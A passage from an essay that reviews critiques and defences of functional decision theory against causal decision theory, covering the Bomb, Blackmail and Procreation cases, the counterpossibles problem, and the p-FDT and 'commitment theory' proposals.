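The same ambiguity leads to a false charge against CDT in *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (July 2026), a defence of FDT. According to an appendix, a CDT agent "simply can't credit the existence of reliable predictors of itself" and can't learn that they exist, however often it watches them succeed. But a CDT agent can be 99% confident that the prediction matches her choice. She holds the prediction fixed when she compares her options, but this doesn't limit what she can believe. The appendix cites Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller of boxes as support, but their example suggests the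 opposite. Their CDT agent pays 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale because she believes that the seller can predict her.

### "Decision problem"

MacAskill uses "decision problem" to mean the situation the agent is in now, with everything she knows about it. Abram Demski, replying beneath the *Critique*, also includes what he calls the problem's construction, "a well-specified way to predictably put agents into that scenario". He thinks nobody should state a problem without one, and he judges agents by how well they do across the whole construction.

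These meanings lead to opposite answers in MacAskill's Bomb case, where the agent can see a bomb in Left and taking Right costs $100.

| What counts as the problem | Taking Left | Taking Right |
|---|---|---|
| The situation the agent now faces | She burns to death | She pays $100 |
| The whole construction | She almost certainly finds no bomb and pays nothing, with a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death | She almost certainly pays $100 |

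Left is the better policy here only if the predictor is extremely accurate. Suppose the agent would give up $10 million to avoid burning to death. If the predictor erred more than about once in 100,000 cases, Right would be the better policy, and both FDT and CDT would recommend it.

One commenter on the *Critique* also noticed a gap in the construction. The predictor simulated the agent, but MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, and the predictor would have put no bomb in the box. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake. She can take Right without changing what the simulation did, so Demski's approach recommends Right too. The two approaches disagree only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* fixes this with a version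 called Bomb*, in which the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. Bomb* also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up.

MacAskill claims that FDT does "very poorly" at achieving utility "on any precisification" of what that means. This is too strong, because on Demski's reading FDT does well in Bomb. But defenders are also wrong to reply that an FDT agent never sees the bomb, because MacAskill gave the predictor an error rate, so the agent sometimes will.

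Bentham's Bulldog has a similar case in which everyone in the world is asleep. A predictor wakes you only if he forecasts that, thirty years later, you will cut off your own leg for no benefit. His forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and you would much rather wake up. Nearly everyone who would cut off a leg wakes, and nearly everyone else stays asleep. But thirty years after waking, cutting off your leg can't make it any more likely that you woke, so Bentham's Bulldog thinks doing it is plainly irrational.

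*Pragmatic FDT* compares Bomb to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but loses money if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A company known to refuse will almost never have to, though it suffers badly if he misjudges it. The post sums up the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and holds that the word "rational" doesn't settle who is right. (One sentence in the post gets MacAskill's set-up backwards, with the bomb going into Left if the predictor forecast Left, but the argument uses the correct version.)

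### "Option"

In Blackmail, Schwarz uses "pay" and "refuse" as names for acts, while functional decision theorists use them for outputs of a decision function or for policies. Schwarz thinks the agent has two options, to pay or to refuse, and asks how it could be relevant that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." For a functional decision theorist, it is on the table in a sense, because the blackmailer's forecast depends on the output the agent chooses.

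The LessWrong user dxu gave the best-known reply to Schwarz in January 2019. According to dxu, Schwarz makes the "extremely natural assumption" that the person being blackmailed is real, when she might be a hypothetical person the blackmailer is considering before he decides whether to make the threat. If she pays, she is almost certainly real, but if she refuses, she is probably hypothetical, and her refusal protects the real person from blackmail. So dxu thinks her decision determines which of the two she is.

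When a reader sent Schwarz dxu's reply in 2020, he answered that dxu had misunderstood his post. He said he had claimed only that FDT was counterintuitive, that its supporting arguments had not persuaded him, and that the paper left it underdeveloped and badly presented. He was sure that he was the real version of himself and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. He could see roughly what dxu meant, he said, but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice.

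Schwarz was right that dxu's reply describes the FDT point of view without arguing for it. He was also aware of the assumption that dxu said he had missed. He concedes in his original post that neither side can prove its judgement about Blackmail "from neutral premises", and says in his answer that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it.

Taken literally, dxu's reply doesn't count against CDT either. Suppose the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or a conscious simulation in the blackmailer's computer, and she cares about the real person either way. If she is the simulation, refusing will cause the blackmailer to leave the real person alone. A causal decision theorist who thought she was likely enough to be the simulation would refuse. Bentham's Bulldog rules this out by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent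 knows she isn't the simulation. He adds that a selfish simulation would have no reason to help the real person anyway.

*Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022) defends a broader view of the agent that doesn't depend on this kind of uncertainty. If the same algorithm runs in many places, it argues, "there is no additional fact about which one is really you". An agent who thinks of herself this way can count what all her copies do among her options. Most causal decision theorists think of the agent as one person in one place. The disagreement is about personal identity, and Yudkowsky and Soares's readers could hardly be expected to resolve it from a paper about choice.

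### Whether the critics misread FDT

James made the most specific version of the reverse charge in October 2022. Schwarz had written that under FDT you should not pay a blackmailer even $1 to avoid ruin. He had added that the blackmailer was fallible, so an FDT agent might face the threat. James called this a major mistake, because an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough.

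To check James's point, suppose exposure would cost the agent $100,000. The blackmailer usually threatens only people who would pay, but with some small probability he threatens the agent whether or not she would pay. If her policy is to pay, she always gets the threat and loses $1.

| Chance that he threatens her regardless | Expected loss from a policy of refusing | What FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
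| 1 in 100 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 | Either |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.10 | Refuse |

So a blackmailer who is about as reliable as the usual Newcomb predictor would get his dollar from an FDT agent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own blackmail case, Fiona would also have paid the $1,000 if the chance of a mistaken threat had been 0.0011 instead of 0.0009.

Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on how fallible the blackmailer is. But he pointed out that an FDT agent does refuse to pay $1 to some highly reliable blackmailers, and asked James where the major mistake was. The passage James quoted described the blackmailer only as "not infallible". The post now adds "but extremely reliable", which makes the claim correct. James had found a gap in the wording, but Schwarz had not misunderstood the theory.

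Schwarz ended his reply by saying that FDT was struggling in academic philosophy partly because of its defenders' "hubris". He contrasted serious discussion with declaring opponents stupid and "misinterpreting their arguments so as to make them look weak". James had indeed called technical slips "very concerning" without asking what Schwarz meant. But Schwarz had also used harsh language, calling FDT's recommendations "insane".

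They also disagreed about Procreation, the case of the woman whose father may have used FDT to decide whether to have children. James called the case impossible. He argued that the father's existence didn't depend on his own choice in the way the woman's depended on hers, so the father would have stayed childless. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the woman had reason to believe her father faced the same choice, not that he did.

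Suppose a happy life is worth 10 to her, a miserable one 8, and never existing 0. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that her father's choice matched FDT's output in her case. If that output is "no children", she has a 50% chance of never existing, so the option is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, against 8 for having children. Under FDT she should therefore have children, as Schwarz says. If the chance of a match is only 10%, "no children" is worth 9, and she should stay childless. Under CDT she should stay childless in both cases, because she already exists.

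James's objection has some force, because Yudkowsky and Soares define an output relative to the agent's beliefs and her model of the situation. If her father didn't have the same doubts about his own father, his function had a different input, and FDT doesn't determine whether the two outputs would change together. Schwarz's argument works only if "the exact same choice" covers those beliefs too. His application of FDT is reasonable, but the theory is too vague to confirm it.

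Schwarz's further claim, that FDT agents in Procreation have much worse lives than CDT agents, is less fair. Another reader objected in January 2022 that the two agents don't face the same payoffs. In Schwarz's sense of "decision problem" they do, since both already exist and both had fathers who followed FDT. But a CDT agent whose father followed CDT and faced the same choice would probably never have been born. By giving both agents an FDT father, Schwarz lets the CDT agent benefit from a choice that CDT would have advised against.

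The critics accurately report that FDT needs counterpossibles, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, which proposes an alternative, quotes their statement and calls the requirement a "big challenge for FDT". Schwarz illustrates the difficulty using the proof that there is no largest prime. A mathematician supposes that there is one, derives a contradiction, and accepts that the contradiction would hold if the supposition were true. If FDT's suppositions worked that way, anything would follow from "FDT outputs two-boxing", including that the opaque box holds a round square. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem may assume that FDT's outputs for other problems stay the same. If not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

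MacAskill goes further and argues that a world with different arithmetic would have no atoms or electrons, and so nothing of value. But he acknowledges that this "isn't what Y&S are wanting us to imagine", so he is objecting to the theory, not misreporting it. Bentham's Bulldog overstates his case when he concludes that there is "literally no situation" in which anyone can derive an answer from FDT. In an earlier footnote, he makes an exception for two algorithms whose outputs always match. The twins' prisoner's dilemma with exact copies is such a case.

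MacAskill also objects that FDT gives the wrong answer in most versions of Newcomb's problem. For example, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running the agent's algorithm, so FDT recommends two-boxing. Several defenders are happy with that result and think it was a mistake to expect anything else. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025) makes a general version of this charge in its title, and opens with Yudkowsky and Soares's statement of the problem. But that statement gives only the predictor's 99% record, not how she makes her predictions, so a reader could easily conclude that FDT one-boxes whenever the predictor is reliable. MacAskill considered the defenders' answer, which Demski had suggested to him, and replied that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the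 predictor's method.

### The proposals of July 2026

Bentham's Bulldog's June 2026 post prompted another round of replies, two of which made substantial concessions. *Pragmatic FDT* concedes that the critics are right about FDT as stated, because the theory relies on counterpossible reasoning and does not define when two algorithms are the same. It calls these failures of formulation and offers a replacement, p-FDT.

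A p-FDT agent starts from the act that CDT recommends. She then looks elsewhere for processes that match her own decision process, using ordinary methods such as comparing code or testing how both respond to the same inputs. She estimates the probability that a match is real, and departs from CDT only if doing so has a higher expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who otherwise expects an empty box would take one box if she thought there was more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the predictor was simulating her.

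This answers one of MacAskill's examples quite well. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. He says there is no fact about whether the two run the same algorithm, because that depends on what the sign means there. A p-FDT agent doesn't need such a fact, because anyone who knows how to translate the signs can use one calculator to predict the other.

*Pragmatic FDT* also accepts MacAskill's complaint that FDT's advice can change abruptly as a predictor becomes slightly more sophisticated, and adds "It's worse than that", since the advice can change more than once. An agent might two-box against a crude predictor, one-box against a good simulator, and two-box again if she is clever enough to tell that she isn't in the simulation. The post regards this as correct behaviour. But p-FDT still has to assume that the matching process counts as changing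 with the agent when she chooses. A causal decision theorist will ask why it should count that way, and better methods of finding matches don't provide a reason.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* concedes more about terminology. It invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to doing. Someone who has made it pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, refuses to give in to blackmail, and takes the box with the bomb, but the post no longer calls these choices rational. It would leave the question of which choices are rational to decision theory, while commitment theory would study "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational".

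On these terms, nobody has to say that CDT gets Blackmail or Bomb wrong. A causal decision theorist can agree that binding oneself is often wise, as MacAskill does with global CDT. But the post claims too much in calling the great commitment "tautologically" good. Whether the commitment helps depends on which predictors one will meet, as Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge shows. Under CDT, it also can't influence a prediction that someone has already made. The post argues that nobody has been predicting people closely enough for this to matter, which is plausible for humans but less so for a program that someone has already copied. The post also says the agent still needs "the correct counterfactuals" to choose a commitment, so the dispute about "if" remains.

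Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objected that the new name concedes too much. He thinks winning the argument about what "rational" means is more important than making the recommendations easier to accept. He wants to keep open the possibility of a better account of rationality, on which people should always do what is rational. If that is the aim, philosophers were right to treat FDT as a rival to CDT, and FDT's defenders need to give them an argument about rationality.

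The post presents the new name mainly as a way to start a conversation, and a footnote says the framing "ultimately fails because no one can actually avoid metaphysics". The same writer's later sequence, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, argues that the full LessWrong view doesn't make sense without metaphysical commitments, and then defends some. This supports part of Schwarz's answer to dxu. Schwarz had asked for an argument that a merely hypothetical version of himself should matter to his choice. On this account, such an argument has to come from metaphysics.
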